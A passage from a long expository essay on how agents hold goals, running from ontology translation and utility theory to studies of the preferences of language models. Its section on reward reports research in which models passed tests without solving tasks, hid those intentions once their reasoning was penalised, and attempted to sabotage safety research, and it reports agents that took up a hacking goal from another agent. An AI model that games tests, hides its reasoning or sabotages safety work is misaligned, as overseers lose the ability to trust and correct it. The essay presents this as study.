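| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

To see how the scoring works, suppose the agent is in new cell 5 and moves left. The translation puts it in old cell 4, and the old model predicts that it will move to old cell 3. Translating back gives new cell 4 with a probability of about 0.72 and new cell 3 with about 0.28. The new model predicts cell 4 for certain, so the translation is roughly right but gets a penalty of −ln 0.715, or about 0.34. The penalty would be 0 for a perfect prediction and infinite for a translation that ruled out cell 4. The computer adds up these penalties for every state and both actions, in both directions, along with similar penalties for wrong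 predictions about what the agent will see.

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The result is less obvious for a goal in the middle. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of its four cells. In the new model, cell 4 has a utility of 1 and cell 3 has about 0.5, so the agent goes to cell 4. That is correct if the designers meant "one step from the right-hand end", but wrong if they meant "third from the left". In the old model these were the same cell, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant.

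The method involves other arbitrary choices. The search found several mappings that no small change would improve, and a different measure of error might favour a different mapping. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models.

A translation like this would probably handle the extra neutrons. Carbon atoms with six or seven neutrons form almost the same bonds, so the old model predicts both well, and both would match its "carbon atom". But the method compares only predictions, so if the designers wanted the diamonds for a purpose that depended on the neutrons, the translation would ignore that purpose.

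### Valuing things that may not exist

A similar problem arises when one agent tries to help another whose model of the world is different. John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. For example, a person may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just want to believe that they are. Wentworth (2020) asks in *The Pointers Problem* what an AI system should do for her if there are no ghosts.

Ghosts are an extreme case, but people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. Statisticians call these latent variables. People also care about how these things really are, even if they will never find out. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We would mind if the engraver left our names off, although we might never know.

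An AI system designed to help a person may therefore make wrong predictions if it uses her model of the world. But if it uses its own, better model, the things she cares about may not appear in it.

Asking her does not avoid the dilemma. The system could show her pictures of possible worlds and ask her to rank them. If one world contains a massacre in a distant country, she may not notice it unless the pictures include a news report. The system could then conclude that she prefers massacres to stay out of the news. It could instead ask her to rank its possible actions, but she cannot foresee all their effects, and some may not fit her model of the world at all. Someone who lived before modern biology could not have judged a proposal for genetic engineering.

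The system also can't learn everything from her choices. If nothing she does will affect a certain stranger, her behaviour reveals nothing about how much she cares about his happiness. Armstrong and Mindermann showed how people's mistakes hide their goals, but this problem would remain even if she were perfectly rational.

Wentworth thinks some latent variables correspond to real patterns in the world. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. An alien with a very different model could notice the pattern too. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably correspond to nothing. He offers no general method for telling which of a person's concepts correspond to something real, or what they correspond to, and he considers this problem the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI systems with human values.

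In a review of Wentworth's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares his problem to de Blanc's, but with two agents instead of one that changes its mind. She adds that people learn, so they don't have a single fixed model either. In her proposed solution, an agent's values refer to a loose model that leaves much about the world unspecified. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers comes with a translation into the loose model, so its goal applies to all of them from the start. A loose model might describe diamond only as a hard, clear crystal with certain chemical properties, and a theory of atoms or of quantum fields could fill in the details. The loose model never changes, so it would still be a problem if the designers left something important out of it.

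### Three assumptions about worlds and utility

Abram Demski, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, blames the way people usually think about utility functions. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a view that he calls reductive utility. It combines three claims:

1. A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's beliefs are about which of these configurations is the real one.
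2. The agent's preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each world.
3. This function is computable. Given a full description of a world, some program can work out its utility as accurately as anyone asks, and then stop.

The first claim is that a world consists of basic physical facts, such as the positions of particles, and that these facts determine everything else. Demski compares this to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere". He allows for small exceptions, such as beliefs about where in the universe the agent is.

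The second claim lets an agent care about things it will never observe, but it also requires the utility function to identify those things among the physical facts. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. The diamond machine would need a diamond detector written in terms of the true fundamental physics, which its designers don't know. The claim also rules out uncertainty about value once all the physical facts are known, so moral facts, if there are any, must follow from the physical ones.

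The third claim is attractive because an agent has to use its utility function to make decisions, and it is hard to see how an agent could use a number it cannot calculate. Demski worried that nobody held all three claims, but at least one reader did, and described in a review of the post the dread of recognising the view as their own.

### A button to press on any day

Demski tests the third claim with a thought experiment about a button. The agent gets 10 if it presses the button on any day, and −10 if it never does. There is no penalty for waiting, so on any given day the agent is willing to leave the button until tomorrow. If it does this forever, it ends up with −10.

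We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the string for a 1 and print 10 when it finds one. If the agent never presses the button, the program searches forever and prints nothing.

No cleverer program can succeed either. Suppose that one could calculate the utility of every world to within 1:

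1. Give it the string that contains only zeros. It has to print a number between −11 and −9.
2. It has to stop before it prints its answer, so it can have read only finitely many digits. Suppose that it read none beyond day 1,000.
3. Now give it the string with a 1 on day 1,001. Every digit it reads is the same as before, so it prints the same number.
4. The utility of this world is 10, so the answer is wrong by at least 19.

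The same argument applies to any program, whichever day it stops on. A computable utility function therefore has to be continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense, which means the distant future makes almost no difference to its value.

A defender of reductive utility could make the reward shrink with delay. If pressing on day t were worth −10 + 20 × 0.9ᵗ, a program that had read 28 zeros could safely print −10, because any later press would add less than 1. But this would give the agent a reason to hurry, which the original utility function did not. The defender could also welcome the exclusion of goals like the original one, since it removes the paradox of endless delay too. Demski thinks anyone who considers the original goal legitimate has a reason to give up reductive utility.

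### Assigning numbers to propositions

The alternative is Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped to axiomatize. It let the mother leave an impossible gamble unranked. The theory starts from propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "there is a diamond in the box", and gives each one a probability and a desirability. An agent doesn't need to think of complete worlds. Bolker's axioms even assume that every proposition, however detailed, can be made more specific.

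The desirabilities have to fit together. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

where V is desirability and P is probability. The desirability of "A or B" is therefore an average, weighted by how likely each is. Reductive utility also accepts this formula, but it derives the desirability of a proposition from the utilities of the worlds in which the proposition is true. Jeffrey's theory treats the desirabilities as basic and requires only that they obey the formula.

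Suppose the diamond machine gives "there is a diamond in the box" a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 10. It then learns that diamonds can be light or heavy, depending on their neutrons. It gives "a light diamond" a probability of 0.45 and "a heavy diamond" a probability of 0.05. If it values them at 11 and 1, the formula gives

(0.45 × 11 + 0.05 × 1) / 0.5 = 10.

The machine can therefore keep its original desirability for diamonds while it works out how desirable each of the two kinds is. It can prefer diamonds to an empty box without having a utility function over quantum states. But values of 10 and 10 would also satisfy the formula. It limits how the machine can extend its goal to new distinctions, but doesn't determine a single extension.

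Jeffrey's theory also changes the division between goals and means. Desirability resembles value in the corridor example, where entering C had no reward but a high value because it led to D. "The machine buys a drill" is desirable if a drill makes diamonds likely, and less desirable if the machine learns that the drill is broken. Probabilities and desirabilities are still different numbers, but the theory has no separate list of final outcomes from which all other desirabilities must be derived.

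The button becomes easier to handle. Suppose the agent thinks it will press on day 1 with probability 1/4, on day 2 with probability 1/8, on day 3 with probability 1/16 and so on. These add up to 1/2, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that it never presses. Each day without a press changes its estimates:

| Days without a press | Probability that it ever presses | Desirability of its situation |
|---|---|---|
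| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

The agent can calculate every number in the table without examining an endless string of digits. Since "I press today" has a desirability of 10, it presses on the first day.

Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. This version uses no utility function and lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through a series of bets. He admits that such an agent might delay forever if waiting brought some benefit. Each day it could believe that it would press the button eventually, and no finite amount of evidence would prove it wrong. The agent's builders might object strongly, so he treats this as an unsolved alignment problem.

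### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the changing vocabulary of physics is a real problem. But in her review of his post, she finds his case for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework weak because the framework only hints at a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirabilities. It would also need theorems showing that an agent built this way behaves sensibly. The light and heavy diamonds illustrate her point, since the averaging formula is as consistent with values of 10 and 10 as with 11 and 1.

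Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. She would rather understand the simplest cases thoroughly before generalising, and researchers do not yet understand agents with computable utility functions that well.

The framework does not always make uncomputable utilities manageable, either. In her counterexample, someone picks a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each digit of its code. The button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps, and never goes down if the program never halts. We can easily simulate any number of days by running the program for that many steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision. If we call it Ω, the desirability of the agent's situation is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω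 − 10, which the agent cannot calculate either. The earlier table worked because its probabilities followed a simple pattern.

In the discussion below the post, Demski conceded that he had combined three separate points into one false choice. The first is that beliefs can be about propositions without any complete worlds. The second is that utilities can attach to propositions too. The third is that, if they do, it is more natural to allow an uncomputable utility function over worlds. Kosoy's counterexample applies mainly to the third point. The diamond machine needs only the first two, and her complaint about those is that Demski has not finished the theory.

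### Utility defined on computations

She also replies that an agent can have a utility function that still applies after its theory of physics changes. She and Alexander Appel developed a theory of such agents in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021).

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described in an interview (AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022) as a way to analyse learning programs when we cannot assume that their hypotheses include the true environment. An embedded agent like Emmy is always in this position, because she is smaller than her world. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution and minimises its expected loss, where a loss is a utility with the sign reversed. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions, treats none as likelier than the others, and minimises the worst expected loss in the set.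 Suppose one way of making diamonds has an expected loss of 2 under one distribution and 8 under another, and a second way has 5 and 6. A Bayesian agent that gave the distributions equal weight would choose the first way, because its average loss is 5 and the second's is 5.5. An infra-Bayesian agent would choose the second, because its worst expected loss is 6 and the first's is 8.

Kosoy and Appel define utility on which computations the universe runs and what their results are, rather than on physical states, because each theory of physics has its own set of states. A computation counts as running if the physical history of the universe depends on its result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. The universe has run that computation if someone has worked it out on a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid, because the history then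 fits only one answer. It hasn't if the history would have been the same whether the answer was 16 or 42. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform converts an agent's joint beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about which computations are running.

The diamond machine's designers pick any theory in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as the quantum mechanics of atoms, and imagine a program that simulates it. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate that history. When the machine switches from a theory of atoms to one of quantum fields, it revises its beliefs about how the universe runs these computations, but its utility function stays the same. Kosoy and Appel accept that two definitions of diamond could agree in our universe and differ in another, and they leave the choice between them to whoever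 sets the goal. They had not worked out what to do if the chosen theory involves chance.

Kosoy and Appel reject the seemingly simpler option of a direct translation between theories, like de Blanc's, because it makes bizarre hypotheses too plausible to an agent that favours short descriptions. Once a hypothesis includes a way of recognising paperclips, it takes few extra words to add that a constant of nature doubles if every paperclip is red. Physics alone has no short way to describe a paperclip, so without the translation such a law would be long and the agent would give it little weight.

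If utility is defined on computations, a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a diamond would seem to count as a diamond, because the theory does not distinguish between ways of running a computation. That may be acceptable for minds, since many people would care about a simulated person. But someone who wanted diamonds for drill bits would feel cheated, much as Alice would if her assistant used a delusion box.

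### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel admit a bigger drawback. Their original theory implies what they call the monotonicity principle: an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, other things being equal. It follows that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world never makes things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself never does harm.

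The principle follows from how the bridge transform works. The transform can establish that a computation is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the universe might always reveal it. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore has to allow for any bad computation that might be running undetected.

Kosoy explains the principle with an agent whose only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room. Suppose that it likes red, dislikes green and would rather experience nothing than green. The theory replaces each loss with the highest loss among the outcomes that include at least the same experiences:

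| What the agent experiences | Loss it would assign | Loss the theory uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Red only | −5 | 0 |
| Green only | 5 | 5 |
| Red and green, as separate copies | 0 | 0 |

The agent preferred having nothing to having the green room, but the theory treats the two as equally bad. This matters little for the diamond machine, because it has no reason to want fewer diamonds. The theory fits human values much less well, since people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than none.

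Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses. People may not reason as perfect physicalists, in which case a different theory has to describe them. The mathematics may be wrong. A wish to die might reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife, since an agent can never be sure that death is the end. Or perhaps we should accept the principle. They add that an AI system which followed it on a person's behalf might do little harm, because the system would go wrong mainly when choosing between destroying everything and something even worse. That is somewhat reassuring, but a system that could not recognise a fate worse than extinction would be poorly suited to protecting human values. A year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

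*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents her later mathematics, which removes the principle. A new bridge transform keeps only the beliefs according to which the universe runs no more computations than it has to. An agent can then conclude that a computation isn't running, and can rank nothing at all above the green room.

The change has a drawback, which a footnote to the post illustrates with a single computation that has two possible results. Under the new transform, an agent that knows nothing about how the result relates to physics will conclude that the computation is not running. If it then learns that the result must be the first one, it will conclude that the computation is running. Learning has added a possibility that the agent had ruled out, whereas under the old transform more precise beliefs could only rule possibilities out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar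 repair in their original paper and expected it to damage an agent's ability to learn.

Nobody has yet shown how serious this damage is. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the monotonicity problem as solved and names the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. The theory still needs proofs of an upper limit on how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns which universe it is in. Without them, we can't rule out that a diamond machine would keep its goal through every change of physics and still fail to learn how to make diamonds.

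## A language model asked to choose between outcomes, and whether trained systems have a utility function

The diamond machine's designers set out to write down its goal before building it. Nobody does this for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or part of a word in a text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. If the trained model has a utility function, researchers have to find it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from choices, so researchers can try to find one by asking the model thousands of questions about what it would choose.

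Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Each question presented two of them and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the two options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to pick which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that looked close in utility and that had rarely been compared.

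A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers therefore used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which an outcome's utility varies around an average. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the chance of choosing x over y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the answers, and the researchers check how well these predict the model's choices.

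The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also gave more decisive answers and fewer circular ones. Answers chosen by coin toss would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models' utilities for gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the average utility of the possible results.

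Larger models' choices between $1,000 now and other sums later fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of t months divides the value of money by 1 + kt. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the future, but hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent change its mind as payments get closer. If k is 1, $1,500 in a month is worth $750 now, so the agent prefers $1,000 today. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $1,500 is worth about $107 now and the $1,000 about $77, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. A trader could charge it a fee to choose the later payment and, a year later, another fee to switch back.

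Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated such exchange rates by fitting the utility of saving N lives in a country with the curve a ln N + b. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 lower for the second, saving ten lives in the second country has about the same utility as saving one in the first. GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked directly. An observer then has to decide which answer to believe, as with Alice's morning and midnight statements about ice cream.

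### Whether models value means for what they lead to

*Utility Engineering* also tests for instrumental goals. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations, two final ones, and a probability of getting from each start to each end. For example, if working hard gives a 70 per cent chance of promotion, slacking off gives 20 per cent, and promotion is worth 10 and missing it 0, then working hard has a value of 7 and slacking off 2. The researchers looked for rewards for the two final situations that would explain a model's utilities for all four situations in this way. The error in the fit was smaller for larger models, but it stayed high when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

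We would expect this from a model that values hard work because it leads to promotion. But a model could also have picked up a fixed liking for hard work from people who valued it for that reason, much as Alice's assistant came to value vegetables. We could distinguish the two with a test like the wall in the corridor, by telling the model that hard work never leads to promotion at a certain firm. If the model values hard work only as a means to promotion, it should stop preferring hard work there.

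### Option order, wording and small improvements

Even large models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, though it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues think that models express indifference this way when they have to pick one option. They counted such answers as a 50–50 split between the two outcomes, which gave a much better fit to the models' choices.

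However, the owner of the egg and the album might also answer this way, and she is not indifferent. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by improving one option slightly. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders after one option was raised to $3,001, it would have a preferential gap. The Thurstonian model cannot represent such a gap because it places every outcome on one scale.

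Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, labels and phrasing of their questions, and placed them in long records of software work. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025), which uses models to judge what a person wants, reports less stability. It finds that recent models can be very sensitive to the wording of instructions and the order of the options. These findings are compatible, because a whole ranking can stay much the same while many close comparisons flip.

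Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's estimates of what a person would pay are consistent with each other in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If the model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to swap the vase for the lamp. They conclude that no single utility function can accurately summarise these estimates. This inconsistency is a problem for assistants that choose on a person's behalf, but only indirect evidence about a model's own preferences.

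*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) presents a more direct challenge, starting from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers a new park to a new library should normally also prefer a better park to the same library. If it prefers the better park to the original one but chooses the library over the better park, its preferences are circular.

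They turned 146 outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and kept the 100 ladders that passed a series of checks, including whether another model could put the versions in the right order. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. For each ladder and each of the 30 outcomes, this gives a curve of seven percentages, which should never fall as the version improves. The table shows how often the curves passed this test:

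| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a curve fails if it drops even once, such as from 50 to 48 per cent. Seven different numbers in random order would be in ascending order only once in 5,040 times, so even the smallest model's answers are far from random, although a flat curve also passes. The middle model did better than the largest, which is evidence against a simple link between size and coherence. The models seem to have a rough ranking of very different outcomes but seem less reliable about small improvements.

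### Whether stated choices predict action

A ranking matters more if it affects what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, although the answers are still only stated preferences. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also retrained a small model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, while the share of open questions on which it named its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

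Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the choice experiment on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving people from a named country, if the model's entry won. Three other models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

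| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason first on the essay task. The models wrote no better when 1,000 lives were at stake than when the competition had no stated outcome. They could have written better, since simply asking them to work hard improved their entries.

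In the formal picture, this failure could come from any of the three parts of an agent. The models may not prefer the outcomes, may not believe in the sponsor, or may not weigh consequences when deciding how well to write. Disbelief alone does not explain the results, because harmful causes made the writing worse. The third explanation is the most plausible, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may reflect a habit of refusing rather than a calculation.

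Zhou and Ackerman conclude that an alarming stated preference is not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence covers only effort on writing tasks, and they did not test the most advanced models. A preference could still affect which action a model takes. They cite Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model that ranks lives by nationality might therefore give biased advice about aid, even if the prospect of saving lives did not improve its essays.

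Researchers can also infer preferences from behaviour in games and compare them with stated choices, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The paper estimates a model's preferences with a rule that allows for noisy choices and occasional random answers. As in Alice's case, the estimated preferences depend partly on the assumptions about mistakes.

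### Whether a model comes to want its reward

Training is another possible source of a utility function. Smart and colleagues describe the usual approach as encoding people's preferences in a reward function and adjusting the model so that its output maximises this reward. Levine cites an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that a model trained this way does not necessarily have reward as its goal.

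Turner argues that in many training methods the reward only determines how much the program changes. Suppose Alice's assistant gives roasting and boiling potatoes equal scores, so it is equally likely to do either. It roasts them, and Alice presses her button, which gives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, a standard training rule raises the score for roasting by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and lowers the score for boiling by the same amount. The assistant will now roast potatoes about 73 per cent of the time, by the formula for pairs of recordings. The reward was a multiplier in this calculation, which did not require the assistant to predict the reward or represent it at all.

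If the assistant never taped down the button during training, no reward ever strengthened a tendency to tape it. It might later work out that taping the button would produce rewards, but if training has only strengthened its tendencies to cook well, knowing this gives it no motive to tape the button. AIXI, by contrast, is defined by a formula that selects whatever leads to the most reward. Turner doesn't rule out that a trained system could want reward. An assistant that once taped the button by accident would be rewarded for it and might do it again.

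Some language models never receive a reward of this kind. Smart and colleagues mention direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward model. This training still shapes what the model does, but it provides no reward signal for the model to seek.

Experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which Levine also cites, show that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward specified. In one experiment, an agent trained on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the reward during training.

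Research from AI laboratories gives evidence on both sides. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. The model sometimes made the tests pass without solving the task, and its written reasoning described the plan. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. It was apparently aiming for a passing score rather than what the user wanted, which is close to wanting reward.

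In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Training rewarded the same cheating in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what else the models learned. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to an action, which can include how the model understood the situation.

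Models can also acquire goals after training. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking a website, and Levine notes that they got this goal from another AI agent rather than a human. He says a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

### A model of the world hidden in a policy

The case for separating goals from means is stronger for agents that can pursue many goals. Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that such an agent's policy must contain an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can extract the model from the policy alone.

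The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these chances never change. The agent must accept goals from a large family, including long sequences of smaller goals. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The fraction can be small, so the theorem also covers agents that usually fail.

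For example, suppose we want to extract from an agent's policy how often a stiff door opens when the agent pushes it. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways: press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. An agent that chooses well will press blue when k is low and red when k is high. If it switches at 70, its policy implies that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. The possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of goals in the sequence, so quadrupling the number of pushes halves it.

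The recovered chances describe the door whatever the agent's goal, so the agent's policy separates into goals and a model of the world that serves all of them. But the theorem does not show that the agent stores this model separately. It also requires the observer to know the agent's goal, since behaviour alone does not reveal both goals and beliefs.

An agent with only one goal may need to know much less. Levine gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room warm as long as nobody changes the wiring. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder, because it has no model of what its output does.

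Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much a policy for a single goal reveals about the environment. They consider the goals used by Richens and colleagues unnatural, because those goals have to be written in a formal language for statements about time. They assume instead that the agent maximises one reward function, which can be any non-constant function of states. If every possible environment is equally likely at first, learning the best policy provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions in each.

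With four states and two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. Each is best in a sixteenth of the possible environments, so learning which one is best gives 4 bits of information about the environment. A full description of the environment needs 24 separate probabilities, which 4 bits are far too few to determine. Knowing the best policy for one goal therefore gives some information about the environment, but usually not enough to work out the best policy for another.

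### Goals as predictions

The neuroscientific theory of active inference describes goals and beliefs in the same mathematical terms. In Levine's account, an agent has a goal distribution, g, which gives higher probabilities to observations the agent wants more. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so the less the agent wants an observation, the more surprising it is. An animal whose goal distribution favours a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and looks for warmth to make its prediction come true.

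Levine gives a formula that turns this description into a utility function over histories:

u(history) = log g(x₁) + log g(x₂) + … + log g(x_N),

where x₁ to x_N are the observations. Suppose g gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms, each warm observation adds −0.11 and each cold one adds −2.30. Two warm observations have a utility of about −0.21, and one of each has about −2.41. Minimising expected surprise is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

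The translation also works in the other direction. If warmth is worth 1 and cold 0, we can give them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, whose logarithms, −0.31 and −1.31, also differ by 1. Any bounded utility function on single observations has an equivalent goal distribution, so describing goals as predictions does not by itself change what goals an agent can have. The utility still depends only on observations, so an agent could get high utility from false images in a delusion box. And because the utility adds up one term per observation, it cannot reward the robot on the grid for continuing in one direction unless each observation also shows which way the robot last moved.

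Active inference adds a second term, and the agent chooses the policy with the lowest

Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ),

where zₜ is the hidden state of the world at step t, and I(zₜ; xₜ) is the information that the agent expects its next observation to give about that state. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser wants information only because it leads to better choices. This agent values it directly, which saves it some of the work of planning. Information that would normally be a means has become part of what the agent pursues.

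A well-known objection to the theory is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room. It would if it measured surprise against its own predictions, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent sends itself an endless string of zeros. The usual reply is that the agent measures surprise against its goals, and a hungry animal does not aim to observe an empty room. The information term gives the animal another reason to leave.

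Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* contrasts utility functions with goal-models, which represent how someone wants the world to be, just as world-models represent how they think it is. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually by simple features such as how much people consume. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect who wants to build a great cathedral may have a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but no idea how to score every worse cathedral or compare gambles between them. She works by making changes that bring the building closer to her ideal.

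Ngo compares this to a rocket locked on a target, which keeps checking and correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. This works best close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far away to steer towards it and first has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people make such choices to maintain an idea of themselves, for example as a good or successful person, so even these choices may depend on steering. He calls his proposal inchoate and admits that he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. The proposal does not yet include anything as precise as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

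A reader's comment on the post gives the decision transformer as a working example of a program that acts by prediction. The program learns to predict what happens in recordings of agents, such as players of Atari games. To make it play, someone tells it that the player eventually wins and asks what the player does next. It plays reasonably well without a utility function, but it does not reliably pick the move most likely to win.

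A language model that says it would prefer a kayak to a horse may likewise be predicting what a helpful assistant would say. If so, its answers could form a consistent ranking even if offering it a kayak didn't lead it to write a better essay. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why Zhou and Ackerman could predict the models' choices so well but not motivate them.

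## A mathematician at work, and activities in which the means are part of the end

Ngo's architect can improve a cathedral without being able to rank every other possible building. A research mathematician has a similar difficulty ranking her options when she decides what to work on. In *What is good mathematics?*, Terence Tao lists 21 qualities that can make a piece of mathematics good, including rigour, beauty, depth, usefulness and clear explanation, and ends the list with "etc., etc." He sees no obvious way to rank all mathematics by quality, although the completeness axiom would require a mathematician to have such a ranking.

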